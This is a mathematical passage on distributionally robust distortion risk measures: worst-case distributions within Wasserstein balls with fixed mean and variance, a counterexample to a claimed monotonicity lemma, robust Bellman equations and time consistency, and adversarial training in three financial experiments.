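For a risk-averse distortion, an adversary limited only by distance adds the same penalty $\varepsilon\|\gamma\|$ to every policy's risk. Coache and Jaimungal therefore also study an adversary that must stay within the radius and preserve the mean and second moment (the average squared cost) of the cost-to-go. Fixing both also fixes the variance.

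Fixing the mean and variance also makes statistical sense, because a moderate sample usually gives more accurate estimates of the mean and standard deviation than of the shape of the worst tenth of outcomes. The adversary can then alter the rest of the distribution. *Robust Distortion Risk Measures* (Bernard, Pesenti and Vanduffel, 2022; published in *Mathematical Finance* in 2024) solves this problem for a single decision. When the radius is zero, the adversary can use only the reference distribution. As the radius increases, the adversary has more choices, and at infinity it can use any distribution with the given mean and variance.

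With the mean and variance fixed, the adversary also can't represent some common errors. For example, if the machine from the first section breaks with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, its mean cost is 3 instead of 2.

Fixing the mean alone changes little. The displacement must average zero, so the adversary's best choice is proportional to $\gamma-1$. The risk then rises by $\varepsilon\sigma_\gamma$, where $\sigma_\gamma^2=\|\gamma\|^2-1$ is the variance of the weight. With uniform costs on $[0,1]$, CVaR at level 0.9 and a radius of 0.1, fixing the mean lowers the worst-case risk from 1.266 to 1.25. The rise still doesn't depend on the reference distribution. Fixing the variance as well lowers the worst-case risk to 1.175 and makes the rise depend on the reference distribution.

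### Three constraints and three unknowns

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the reference distribution, and let $\gamma$ be nondecreasing and not constant. (With a constant weight the risk is the mean, which the adversary can't change.) The adversary solves

$$\max_{G^{-1}}\int_0^1\gamma(u)\,G^{-1}(u)\,du\quad\text{subject to}\quad \int_0^1 G^{-1}(u)\,du=\mu,\quad \|G^{-1}\|=\|F^{-1}\|,\quad \|G^{-1}-F^{-1}\|\le\varepsilon .$$

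Coache and Jaimungal attach a multiplier to each constraint and complete the square, as in the problem without moment constraints. The best choice is now a mixture of the reference quantile function, the weight and a constant:

$$G_*^{-1}=\frac{\lambda F^{-1}+\gamma-a}{b},\qquad \lambda\ge0,\ b>0 .$$

This is nondecreasing because $F^{-1}$ and $\gamma$ are, so no isotonic projection is necessary. The three constraints determine $a$, $b$ and $\lambda$.

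The constraint on the mean gives $a=\lambda\mu+1-b\mu$, and therefore

$$G_*^{-1}(u)=\mu+\frac{\lambda\big(F^{-1}(u)-\mu\big)+\gamma(u)-1}{b}.$$

Write $C=\rho_\gamma(F)-\mu$ for the excess of the reference risk over the mean, which is also the covariance of $F^{-1}$ and $\gamma$. For the variance to equal $\sigma^2$, the denominator must be

$$b=\frac{\sqrt{\lambda^2\sigma^2+\sigma_\gamma^2+2\lambda C}}{\sigma}.$$

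Two quantile functions with the same mean and variance lie exactly $\varepsilon$ apart when their covariance is $K=\sigma^2-\varepsilon^2/2$. For $G_*^{-1}$ and $F^{-1}$, this means $bK=\lambda\sigma^2+C$. Substituting $b$ and solving the resulting quadratic gives

$$\lambda^*=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(-C+K\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\sigma_\gamma^2-C^2}{\sigma^4-K^2}}\right).$$

These formulas are the content of Coache and Jaimungal's Theorem 3.5. As the radius grows, $\lambda^*$ falls, and it reaches zero when

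$$\varepsilon^2=2\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{C}{\sigma\sigma_\gamma}\right).$$

From that threshold on, $\lambda^*$ stays at zero and the adversary has no use for a larger radius.

Coache and Jaimungal justify using multipliers on the grounds that the problem is convex, but the permitted set is not convex, because averaging two different quantile functions with the same mean and variance produces one with a smaller variance. The theorem is still correct. Bernard and colleagues proved the original version from properties of the covariance, and a geometric argument proves it without multipliers.

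### Turning the reference towards the weight

Subtract the mean from each function and divide by its standard deviation:

$$f=\frac{F^{-1}-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad g=\frac{\gamma-1}{\sigma_\gamma},\qquad h=\frac{G^{-1}-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Each result has mean zero and size one, so one can picture all three as points on a sphere of radius 1. The cosine of the angle between two such points is the correlation of the functions. In these terms,

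$$\rho_\gamma(G)=\mu+\sigma\sigma_\gamma\cos\angle(g,h),\qquad W(G,F)=2\sigma\sin\tfrac12\angle(f,h).$$

The second equation is the usual relation between an angle and the straight line joining its endpoints on a circle. Now let $\theta$ be the angle between the reference and the weight, and $\delta$ the largest angle by which the adversary may turn the reference:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\rho_\gamma(F)-\mu}{\sigma\sigma_\gamma},\qquad \varepsilon=2\sigma\sin\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

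(If $\varepsilon$ exceeds $2\sigma$, set $\delta$ to 180 degrees.) The adversary wants $h$ as close to $g$ as possible. Angles on a sphere obey the triangle inequality, so after a turn of at most $\delta$ the remaining angle is at least $\theta-\delta$. The adversary achieves this by moving from $f$ along the shortest arc towards $g$. Every point on the arc is a combination of $f$ and $g$ with nonnegative coefficients, so it is nondecreasing and gives a valid quantile function. The worst-case risk is therefore

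$$\mu+\sigma\sigma_\gamma\cos\big(\max(\theta-\delta,\,0)\big).$$

Before saturation, the coefficients in the theorem are

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma_\gamma}{\sigma}\,\frac{\sin(\theta-\delta)}{\sin\delta},\qquad b=\frac{\sigma_\gamma}{\sigma}\,\frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\delta}.$$

For a small radius, the risk rises by about $\varepsilon\sigma_\gamma\sin\theta$, so the adversary can add less risk when the reference is closer in shape to the weight.

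For uniform costs and CVaR at level 0.9, the ingredients are $\mu=0.5$, $\sigma=0.289$, $\sigma_\gamma=3$ and $C=0.45$. The weight therefore lies 58.7 degrees from the reference. A radius of 0.1 permits a turn of 19.9 degrees, and the risk is $0.5+0.866\cos(38.7^\circ)\approx1.175$. The theorem's coefficients are $\lambda^*\approx19.06$ and $b\approx26.03$, which give these costs:

| Levels $u$ | Reference | Worst case, distance limit only | Worst case, mean and variance also fixed |
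|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.095 to 0.755 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 1.216 to 1.316 | 1.139 to 1.212 |

Raising the tail increases both the mean and the variance, so the adversary has to compensate elsewhere. It lowers the costs between quantile levels 0.36 and 0.9 to bring the mean back down, and raises the lowest costs to reduce the variance. In the body of the distribution, the slope of the quantile function falls to 73% of its original value. These changes use up part of the radius, so the highest tenth of costs rises by only 0.225 on average, compared with 0.316 when only the distance is constrained.

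The machine, assessed with CVaR at level 0.8, is an extreme case. Its quantile function and the weight both jump once, at level 0.8, so their correlation is 1 and $\theta=0$. The robust risk equals the ordinary risk of 10 at every radius, because no distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 4 has a CVaR above 10 at this level. When only the distance was limited, a radius of $\sqrt{20}$ let the adversary double the cost of a breakdown. If the designer's estimate omits the expensive breakdown, fixing the estimate's mean and variance gives no protection against it in this example, however large the radius.

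### When a larger radius stops mattering

Saturation begins when the adversary has turned the reference all the way to the weight, at $\varepsilon=2\sigma\sin(\theta/2)$. The functions $F^{-1}$ and $\gamma$ never have a negative covariance, because both are nondecreasing, so $\theta$ is at most 90 degrees. Saturation therefore always sets in by a radius of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. In the uniform example it begins much earlier, at about 0.283:

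| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Risk, distance limit only | Risk, mean also fixed | Risk, mean and variance also fixed | Remaining slope of the reference, $\lambda^*/b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.108 | 1.100 | 1.071 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 1.266 | 1.250 | 1.175 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.582 | 1.550 | 1.323 | 0.36 |
| 0.283 | 1.845 | 1.799 | 1.366 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.531 | 2.450 | 1.366 | 0 |

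At saturation, $\lambda^*=0$ and the formulas reduce to

$$G_*^{-1}(u)=\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\gamma(u)-1}{\sigma_\gamma},\qquad \rho_\gamma(G_*)=\mu+\sigma\sigma_\gamma .$$

The reference distribution enters only through its mean and standard deviation. The rest of the shape comes from the risk measure. CVaR has a weight with two values, so its saturated worst case has two possible costs. For the uniform example they are 0.404 with probability 0.9 and 1.366 with probability 0.1. Three references with the same mean and standard deviation reach the same endpoint from different starting points:

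| Reference with $\mu=0.5$, $\sigma=0.289$ | Ordinary CVaR at 0.9 | Radius at saturation | Saturated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of 0.211 and 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.333 | 1.366 |
| Uniform | 0.950 | 0.283 | 1.366 |
| Normal | 1.007 | 0.263 | 1.366 |

With the weight $\gamma(u)=2u$, a member of the dual power family that Bernard and colleagues use as an example, the saturated worst case is a uniform distribution. If the reference is also uniform, the worst case is already saturated at radius zero. Bernard and colleagues also plot how the worst case approaches saturation for a standard normal reference and CVaR at level 0.7. The ordinary risk is 1.16, and the worst case levels off at 1.53, at a radius of about 0.69 standard deviations. They write the radius as $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so their threshold for $\varepsilon$ is the square of this radius.

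The limiting value $\mu+\sigma\sigma_\gamma$ was known before the Wasserstein version of the result. Bernard and colleagues credit Li with proving in 2018 that it is the largest risk given only a mean and a variance. For CVaR, $\sigma_\gamma=\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, which gives the classical Cantelli bound on tail risk. Value-at-risk has the same bound, although it ignores everything beyond the quantile. The worst-case distribution for CVaR has a constant quantile function above level $\alpha$, so its quantile there equals its tail average.

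A program that uses Theorem 3.5 must compare the radius with the threshold before computing $\lambda^*$. Coache and Jaimungal place $K^2$ under the square root, which discards the sign of $K$, and $K$ is negative for radii above $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. In the uniform example, applying their expression at a radius of 0.55 without the check gives $\lambda^*\approx7.09$ and a risk of 1.296, below the correct 1.366. A saturated adversary also affects the policy an agent learns, so the choice of radius has to account for saturation.

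Bernard and colleagues let the prescribed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ differ from the reference's values, $\mu_F$ and $\sigma_F$, for example because they come from another data source. The radius must then be at least $\sqrt{(\mu_F-\mu)^2+(\sigma_F-\sigma)^2}$, since otherwise the ball contains no distribution with the prescribed moments. Suppose a designer keeps the uniform reference but has evidence that the standard deviation is 0.35. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case risk is then 1.250 instead of 1.175, and it saturates at 1.55 as the radius grows. The result depends heavily on the prescribed standard deviation, which the adversary cannot change.

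### A chance of profit can raise the robust risk

The recursion that computes values over time relies on monotonicity, which means that a cost that never exceeds another must have no greater risk. In the April 2025 revision of their paper, Coache and Jaimungal state in Lemma B.3 that robust risk measures inherit monotonicity, with or without moment constraints. The claim is false with moment constraints, as the following counterexample shows. It is not from their paper, but readers can check it by hand.

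Compare a sure cost of 0 with a free lottery ticket, which costs $-1$ (a profit of 1) with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The ticket never costs more than 0. With CVaR at level 0.9, both have an ordinary risk of 0, because the ticket's worst tenth of outcomes all cost 0. Now let the radius be 0.1. A sure cost has no variance, so the adversary can't change it and its robust risk is 0. The ticket has mean $-0.1$ and standard deviation 0.3, and the adversary can change its costs as follows:

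| Levels $u$ | Ticket | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | $-1$ | $-0.950$ |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | $-0.042$ |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0 | 0.288 |

Up to rounding, the altered costs still have mean $-0.1$ and mean square 0.1, and their distance from the original is 0.1. The robust risk of the ticket is therefore 0.288. An agent guided by this number would pay 0.28 rather than accept the ticket for free. Once the radius reaches 0.4, where saturation begins, the agent would pay almost 0.8 to avoid the ticket.

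This happens because a possible profit raises the standard deviation, which lets the adversary choose a distribution with a costly upper tail. The example still works if the sure cost is replaced by one with some variance. A cost spread uniformly between 0 and 0.1 is also never below the ticket's cost, but its robust risk is only 0.137. Using a small radius doesn't help either, because the ticket's robust risk is above 0 for every positive radius.

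The proof of Lemma B.3 depends on whether the worst case for the smaller cost lies within $\varepsilon$ of the larger cost. If it does, the proof treats it as a permitted alternative to the larger cost, although it may not have the required moments. If it doesn't, the proof uses the triangle inequality to claim a contradiction. For the ticket, that inequality is $0.1<0.316\le0.1+0.316$, which holds, so there is no contradiction.

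Despite this gap in the proof, the lemma's conclusion is true when the only constraint is a distance limit. The adversary can add the same amount to the larger cost as to the smaller one in each outcome, without moving the larger cost a greater distance. This argument fails with moment constraints, because the same additions may change the larger cost's mean or variance. Cash additivity holds in both cases, because adding a known amount shifts the mean and does not change the variance.

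### Requiring a single peak or symmetry

A two-point worst case is hard to believe when actual costs vary continuously. Liu, Vanduffel and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Distortion Risk Metrics with Wasserstein and Unimodal Constraints*, call such distributions implausible in practice and require the adversary to choose a unimodal one, meaning one with a single peak. The quantile function of a unimodal distribution is continuous, concave up to some level and convex afterwards, though either part may be missing. For a given turning level, these functions form a convex set, and projecting $\gamma+\lambda F^{-1}$ onto it and rescaling the result to the right mean and variance gives the worst case. If the turning level is unknown, one must also maximise over its possible values.

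Liu, Zhang and Zuo (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under symmetry, unimodality, and Wasserstein constraints*, add symmetry around the mean. Symmetry forces the turning level of a unimodal distribution to 0.5, which removes the extra search. At saturation, one can work out all four cases of the uniform example by hand:

| Extra requirement | Saturated worst-case distribution | CVaR at 0.9 |
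|---|---|---|
| None | 0.404 with probability 0.9, 1.366 with probability 0.1 | 1.366 |
| Unimodal | 0.397 with probability 0.85, otherwise spread evenly from 0.397 to 1.768 | 1.311 |
| Symmetric | 0.5 with probability 0.8, $-0.146$ and 1.146 with probability 0.1 each | 1.146 |
| Symmetric and unimodal | 0.5 with probability 0.7, otherwise spread evenly from $-0.413$ to 1.413 | 1.109 |

Requiring unimodality lowers the worst-case risk by only 4%. The adversary replaces the isolated high cost with a long ramp that extends above the highest cost in the two-point worst case. Pesenti similarly concludes, in the undated slides *Risk Bounds under Uncertainty and Model Risk*, that shape information brings "only marginal improvements" to moment-based bounds, and gives this as a reason for adding a Wasserstein ball.

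Symmetry has a larger effect, because the adversary must match every increase in the upper tail with an equal decrease in the lower one. At a radius of 0.1, it reduces the worst-case risk from 1.175 to 1.081. But symmetry is a strong assumption for costs, because it rules out a rare, very high cost unless a very low one, equally far from the mean, is equally likely.

Shape constraints can also leave the adversary with no distribution to choose. The machine's two-point reference is neither unimodal nor symmetric. The nearest unimodal distribution with the same mean and variance is 1.52 away, and the nearest symmetric one is 2.59 away. If the radius is smaller than the distance for the chosen constraint, the permitted set is empty. This can easily happen when an estimated distribution has only a few separate costs, so a designer has to check the minimum radius for each reference distribution.

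Even without unimodality, projection may be needed if the weights decrease somewhere, because the mixture $\lambda F^{-1}+\gamma$ may then decrease too. Bernard and colleagues use isotonic projections to make it nondecreasing. Liu, Vanduffel and colleagues extend the result to distortion functions with jumps, such as that of value-at-risk, by taking the concave envelope of the distortion function combined with a term from the reference distribution. They also show that a portfolio's joint Wasserstein ball still reduces to a one-dimensional one when the mean vector and covariance matrix of the losses are fixed.

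Fixing the mean and variance does not keep costs within their possible range. The uniform reference has costs between 0 and 1, but every worst case in the table includes costs above 1, and the two symmetric ones also include negative costs, which are profits. If the adversary had to keep costs between 0 and 1, the CVaR in this example could rise from 0.95 to at most 1. *On data-driven robust distortion risk measures for non-negative risks with partial information* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives worst cases for losses confined to a bounded, nonnegative range. It uses the empirical distribution of a sample as the reference and fixes the mean and the $p$-th moment, where $p$ is also the order of the Wasserstein distance. When $p$ is above 2, the fixed moment is more sensitive to extreme losses than the variance is.

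## From worst-case distributions to value targets

The worst-case formulas take the reference distribution of the cost-to-go as given. In Coache and Jaimungal's recursion, that distribution depends partly on earlier uses of the same formulas, because the value of the next state is the worst-case risk of the costs that follow.

### The robust Bellman equation

Write $\varrho(Z)$ for the robust risk of a random cost $Z$ with distribution $F_Z$:

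$$\varrho(Z)=\sup_{G\in\mathcal B_\varepsilon(F_Z)}\int_0^1\gamma(u)\,G^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

The set $\mathcal B_\varepsilon(F_Z)$ contains the distributions the adversary may choose. These are all distributions within distance $\varepsilon$ or, for the fixed-moment adversary, those that also keep the mean and variance. The agent then solves the nested problem

$$\min_\pi\ \varrho\Big(c_0+\varrho\big(c_1+\dots+\varrho(c_T)\dots\big)\Big).$$

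Each inner $\varrho$ depends on the state the agent has reached by then, so from an earlier step it is a random number. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the robust risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $s'$ be the next state. Then

$$Q_t(s,a)=\varrho\big(c(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s')\big),\qquad V_t(s)=\min_a Q_t(s,a),\qquad V_{T+1}=0 .$$

This is the Bellman equation, the standard recursion of reinforcement learning, with the robust risk in place of the expected value. For a fixed policy, the policy's action replaces the minimum. A learning algorithm can't compute $\varrho$ exactly, so it moves its estimate of $Q$ towards robust value targets, which are numbers sampled from the worst-case distribution.

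In the machine example, the state with a backlog had an unexplained value of 6. Suppose an agent with a backlog can hire a contractor for exactly 6, or work overtime, which costs 2 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2. On the first day, the agent can also overhaul the machine for 9, which rules out a breakdown. The risk measure is CVaR at level 0.8. The adversary's only constraint is a distance limit with radius $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.447$ in every state, so its best move is always to raise the worst fifth of the costs by 1.

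| State and action | Reference cost-to-go | Worst case | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2, machine intact | 0 | 0, or 1 with probability 0.2 | 1 |
| Day 2, backlog, contractor | 6 | 6, or 7 with probability 0.2 | 7 |
| Day 2, backlog, overtime | 2, or 12 with probability 0.2 | 2, or 13 with probability 0.2 | 13 |
| Day 1, run the machine | 1, or 11 with probability 0.2 | 1, or 12 with probability 0.2 | 12 |
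| Day 1, overhaul | 10 | 10, or 11 with probability 0.2 | 11 |

On day 2 the agent hires the contractor, so a backlog has value 7. A breakdown on day 1 therefore costs $4+7=11$. The adversary then raises this cost to 12, although the 11 already includes the adversary's choice for day 2. When the two day-1 risks are 10 and 9, the agent prefers the overhaul, as it would without an adversary.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

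A simpler method would apply the risk measure once, to the total cost of both days. Without an adversary, this gives:

| Plan made on day 1 | Total cost | CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 9 | 9 |
| Run, and hire the contractor after a breakdown | 0, or 10 with probability 0.2 | 10 |
| Run, and work overtime after a breakdown | 0, 6 or 16, with probabilities 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04 | 8 |

The agent runs the machine and plans to work overtime if it breaks. On day 1, breakdowns make up the whole worst fifth of outcomes, so CVaR averages over everything overtime might cost. That average is 4, which is less than the contractor's 6. But if the machine breaks, the agent applies CVaR to the costs that remain, and the worst fifth of these averages 12, so it hires the contractor instead. The agent chose a plan with a risk of 8, but its actual behaviour has a risk of 10, and it would have done better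 to overhaul the machine. An adversary that perturbs the total once, within the same radius, adds 1 to all three risks and does not fix this inconsistency.

Only an agent that can commit in advance can use the plan with a risk of 8. The nested objective never ranks that plan first, because it evaluates overtime from the agent's position after a breakdown. This makes the nested objective more cautious. It takes the worst fifth of the worst fifth, so it assigns the overtime plan a risk of 16, the average over the worst 4% of total costs. Over twelve steps, nested CVaR at level 0.8 can depend entirely on an event with probability $0.2^{12}$, or about four in a billion. Coache and Jaimungal also give their adversary its full radius again at every step.

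A dynamic risk measure assigns a risk to the remaining costs at each step. Suppose two cost sequences are identical up to some later step, and from that step on the first is no riskier than the second, whatever happened before. The measure is time-consistent if the first sequence is then always no riskier today as well. CVaR of the total cost is not time-consistent, because hiring the contractor is the less risky response to a breakdown on day 2 but belongs to the riskier plan on day 1.

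### What the recursion needs

Ruszczyński (2010) gave conditions under which time consistency is equivalent to a recursion. As Coache and Jaimungal restate it, his theorem applies to risk measures that are normalised (a sequence of zero costs has zero risk), monotone and cash additive. Such a measure is time-consistent if and only if replacing all costs from any later step onward with a single cost equal to their risk at that step does not change the overall risk.

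Let $r$ be the risk, at a later step, of all costs from then on. Compare the original sequence with one that has the same earlier costs, then a charge of $r$, then zeros. By cash additivity and normalisation, the new sequence also has risk $r$ at the later step. Time consistency, applied in both directions, then gives the two sequences the same risk today, which is the recursion. Conversely, if the recursion holds, monotonicity implies that a lower charge in every later state can't raise today's risk, so the risk measure is time consistent.

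Each of the two Wasserstein adversaries lacks one of the three properties, while an adversary with a Kullback–Leibler limit has all three:

| Adversary | Normalised | Monotone | Cash additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance limit only, constant radius | No | Yes | Yes |
| Distance limit with fixed mean and variance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kullback–Leibler limit, constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first is not normalised because a Wasserstein ball around a sure cost of 0 contains distributions with positive costs. This is why an intact machine has a risk of 1 in the example. Moresco, Mailhot and Pesenti (2023), in *Uncertainty Propagation and Dynamic Robust Risk Measures*, introduce a weaker property for such cases, which they call weak recursiveness. Write $R_t$ for the robust risk at step $t$ of the costs $X_{t+1},\dots,X_T$. For every later step $s$, the measure must satisfy

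$$R_t(X_{t+1},\dots,X_T)=R_t\big(X_{t+1},\dots,\,X_s+R_s(X_{s+1},\dots,X_T)-R_s(0),\,0,\dots,0\big).$$

Subtracting the risk of zero stops the recursion from counting it twice. For the machine, this would lower the day-2 values from 7 and 1 to 6 and 0, and the day-1 risks from 12 and 11 to 11 and 10.

Coache and Jaimungal omit the subtraction, arguing that the risk of zero doesn't depend on the policy. This is true when the radius and the distortion are the same in every state. When they vary by state, as the theory allows, the policy affects which states the agent reaches and therefore which risk-of-zero terms it accumulates.

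### Without monotonicity, the best last step can spoil the first

The fixed-moment adversary has the more serious defect. The recursion still produces a number for every state, but choosing the best action in each state no longer minimises the nested objective.

Suppose the agent reaches a state with probability 0.1, and can take or decline a sure profit of 1 there. All other costs are zero. Under the Bellman equation, the agent takes the profit, because the adversary can't alter a sure cost and $-1$ is less than 0. One step earlier, the cost-to-go is then the free lottery ticket from the previous section, which has a robust risk of 0.288 for CVaR at level 0.9 and a radius of 0.1. The Bellman equation therefore selects a policy with a nested risk of 0.288, even though declining the profit would make the cost-to-go a sure 0 and the nested risk 0.

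For the fixed-moment adversary, the policy the equation describes may not be optimal, although Coache and Jaimungal present it as optimal for both adversaries. Each action is the best one given what the agent will do later, so the agent has no reason to abandon the policy along the way, but the policy may not have the lowest risk from the start. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium, here between the agent's present and future selves.

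Moresco and colleagues give a condition, which they call order preservation, that guarantees monotonicity. If one cost never exceeds another, every replacement the adversary can make for the smaller cost must lie at or below some replacement it can make for the larger. Wasserstein balls meet this condition if the larger cost's radius is at least as large as the smaller cost's. A radius proportional to the standard deviation violates it. If the radius is half the standard deviation, the sure cost of 0 has a radius of 0 and the ticket has a radius of 0.15. The ticket's robust risk is $0.15\cdot\sqrt{10}\approx0.474$, even without moment constraints.

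### One perturbation of the final outcome

Jaimungal and colleagues avoid the recursion altogether, because their adversary perturbs only the distribution of the final outcome. Outcomes here are gains, not costs. The agent minimises a negative rank-dependent expected utility,

$$R(Y)=-\int_0^1 U\big(F_Y^{-1}(u)\big)\,\gamma(u)\,du ,$$

where $U$ is a nondecreasing, concave utility function. This combines the two theories of choice from the first section, since $U$ reshapes the outcomes and $\gamma$ weights their ranks. If $U$ is linear, $R$ is a distortion risk measure. If $\gamma$ is constant, it is minus the ordinary expected utility.

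Let $\phi$ be the parameters of the agent's strategy and $X^\phi$ its final outcome. The adversary is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, which takes $X^\phi$ as input and returns an altered outcome $X^\theta$. Together they solve

$$\inf_\phi\ \sup_{\theta\,:\,d_p(X^\theta,X^\phi)\le\varepsilon} R(X^\theta),$$

where $d_p$ is the Wasserstein distance of order $p$. Training alternates between the adversary's inner problem and the agent's outer problem.

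In the inner problem, the adversary maximises its objective minus a penalty for leaving the ball:

$$L=R(X^\theta)-\lambda c-\frac{\mu}{2}c^2,\qquad c=\big(d_p(X^\theta,X^\phi)^p-\varepsilon^p\big)_+ .$$

During training, the algorithm repeatedly adds $\mu c$ to $\lambda$ and multiplies $\mu$ by 1.5, so leaving the ball becomes ever more expensive. (Jaimungal and colleagues write the penalty with a plus sign, which suits their second experiment, where $\theta$ minimises the risk.) With $F_\theta$ and $f_\theta$ for the distribution function and density of $X^\theta$, the gradient is

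$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb E\left[\Big(U'(X^\theta)\,\gamma\big(F_\theta(X^\theta)\big)+p\Lambda\,|X^\theta-X^\phi_c|^{p-1}\,\mathrm{sgn}(X^\theta-X^\phi_c)\Big)\frac{\nabla_\theta F_\theta(x)|_{x=X^\theta}}{f_\theta(X^\theta)}\right].$$

The variable $X^\phi_c$ is the agent's outcome reordered so that its ranks match those of $X^\theta$. The factor $\Lambda$ is $\lambda+\mu c$ outside the ball and 0 inside it. The final fraction measures how far each quantile of $X^\theta$ falls when the parameters change. Ordinary back-propagation gives wrong gradients for CVaR and similar measures because their weights $\gamma$ jump. The formula avoids this problem because it never differentiates $\gamma$. The algorithm estimates the fraction from a batch of simulated outcomes by averaging the gradients of neighbouring outcomes.

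For the outer problem, the envelope theorem allows the algorithm to hold the trained adversary fixed while it differentiates with respect to the agent's parameters. The main term has the same form as before, with $\nabla_\phi$ in place of $\nabla_\theta$:

$$\nabla_\phi L\approx\mathbb E\left[U'(X^\theta)\,\gamma\big(F_\theta(X^\theta)\big)\,\frac{\nabla_\phi F_\theta(x)|_{x=X^\theta}}{f_\theta(X^\theta)}\right].$$

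The full formula has a second term for the policy's effect on the distance. Jaimungal and colleagues remove this term by returning the adversary to the edge of the ball, where $\Lambda=0$, before each outer step. The outer step therefore doesn't account for how a new policy may move a fixed adversary closer to its limit or past it.

### Three financial experiments

All three experiments use a linear utility and, unless stated otherwise, a distortion that puts three quarters of the weight on the worst tenth of outcomes and one quarter on the best tenth. This is the U-shaped weight from the first section, reversed to apply to gains.

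In the first experiment, an investor divides wealth among ten assets without short selling. Asset $i$ has an expected return of $3i$ percent and an individual standard deviation of $2.5i$ percent, and all ten share a common shock with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The Wasserstein distance has order 1. The investor's move towards an equal split at larger radii changed the average returns in the two tails:

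| Radius | Worst tenth | Best tenth | Worst tenth, after the adversary | Best tenth, after the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.41 | 0.071 | 0.401 |
| 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.34 | −0.012 | 0.341 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.29 | −9.942 | 0.285 |

Increasing the radius from 0.001 to 0.01 improved the worst tenth of outcomes but reduced the best tenth. Increasing it further to 1 reduced both. At that radius, the investor loses almost ten times their wealth in the worst tenth of the adversary's outcomes, which can't happen to someone who neither borrows nor sells short.

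The figures also show how close the trained adversary came to its best move. At order 1, that move is to lower only the worst tenth, by ten times the radius, and the adversary came close to it at the two larger radii. At a radius of 0.001, it could have lowered the weighted average of the two tails by 0.0075, but the rounded figures imply it managed only about half that. Training stopped when the risk changed by less than 1%, which is coarse when the largest possible change is about 5%. An explicit worst-case quantile function avoids this problem.

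The second experiment returns to Pesenti and Jaimungal's problem, which has no adversary: improve on a benchmark while staying close to it in Wasserstein distance, here of order 2. The benchmark keeps fixed proportions of wealth in three assets. The learned strategy is a neural network with three hidden layers of 50 units. It trades daily for five years in a simulated market with random interest rates, and may borrow and sell short. Compared with the benchmark, it moved probability from the lowest outcomes to a spike near the 10% quantile, and some into the upper tail. Pesenti and Jaimungal had derived a similar shape analytically, but only for complete markets, where trading can reproduce any payoff. The neural network doesn't need this assumption.

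In the third experiment, a trader buys and sells a single asset whose price tends to return to 1. The trader makes 252 daily trades, holds between −5 and 5 units, and moves the price by trading. Jaimungal and colleagues compared a trader that uses CVaR of the worst tenth of outcomes, two traders whose distortions also give weight to the best tenth, and a risk-neutral trader. The more weight a trader gave to gains, the more aggressively it bet on the price returning to 1. For example, when holding −4 units at a price of 1.25 three quarters of the way through, the CVaR trader buys about 5 units to bring its holding close to zero, while the risk-neutral trader sells about one more. The comparison varies the distortion but keeps the radius fixed, so it shows the effect of risk aversion rather than robustness.

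None of the three experiments tests a learned strategy in a market that differs from the simulator. Training in the first experiment took about 66 minutes on one graphics processor, at 80 seconds per agent update. The method suits problems where only the final outcome matters and the agent can commit to its strategy, as a fund with a fixed mandate might. It also lets the designer set the radius in units of final wealth.

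### What one-step, one-dimensional uncertainty covers

By contrast, the recursion limits the adversary one step at a time, although model errors can affect a whole path. Moresco and colleagues let the adversary's set at each step depend on the entire future of the process. They prove that the resulting robust risk measure is weakly recursive if and only if it can be built from one-step sets, with the risk of zero subtracted along the way. If the measure is also normalised, the same equivalence holds for full time consistency, without the subtraction.

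So a designer who insists on this kind of consistency loses nothing by working with one-step sets. But the theorem doesn't turn every whole-path adversary into a sequence of one-step adversaries. It doesn't cover an adversary that alters the final distribution once under CVaR, because the resulting preferences are inconsistent over time. Measuring distance between whole processes also doesn't necessarily limit how much the adversary can change in total. Moresco and colleagues show that for a Wasserstein ball around the remaining process, the permitted costs at the current step are the same as for a one-step ball of equal radius, because the adversary can leave the later costs alone and use the full radius on the current step.

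The equivalence between CVaR and reweighted probabilities extends to other convex risk measures. Under mild conditions on the adversary's set, any convex one-step risk measure can be replaced by the plain expectation if the set is enlarged to compensate. The reverse can fail, because a Wasserstein adversary may introduce costs above the highest reference cost, and no normalised, monotone and cash additive risk measure can exceed that maximum.

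The other simplification is to perturb the one-dimensional cost-to-go when the errors lie in many variables, such as the returns of several stocks. Tam and Pesenti (2025), in *Bounds for Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, bound what this can miss. Let $\mathbf X$ be the vector of uncertain variables and $h(\mathbf X)$ the resulting cost. Suppose $h$ is $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most $K$ times the change in its input. Then, for any alternative vector $\mathbf Z$,

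$$W^n(F_{\mathbf Z},F_{\mathbf X})\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad W(F_{h(\mathbf Z)},F_{h(\mathbf X)})\le K\varepsilon ,$$

where $W^n$ is the Wasserstein distance between $n$-dimensional distributions. The proof pairs the outcomes of $\mathbf X$ and $\mathbf Z$ as closely as possible and applies $h$ to each pair, which stretches no gap by more than a factor of $K$. A one-dimensional adversary with radius $K\varepsilon$ therefore covers every error in the inputs of size up to $\varepsilon$.

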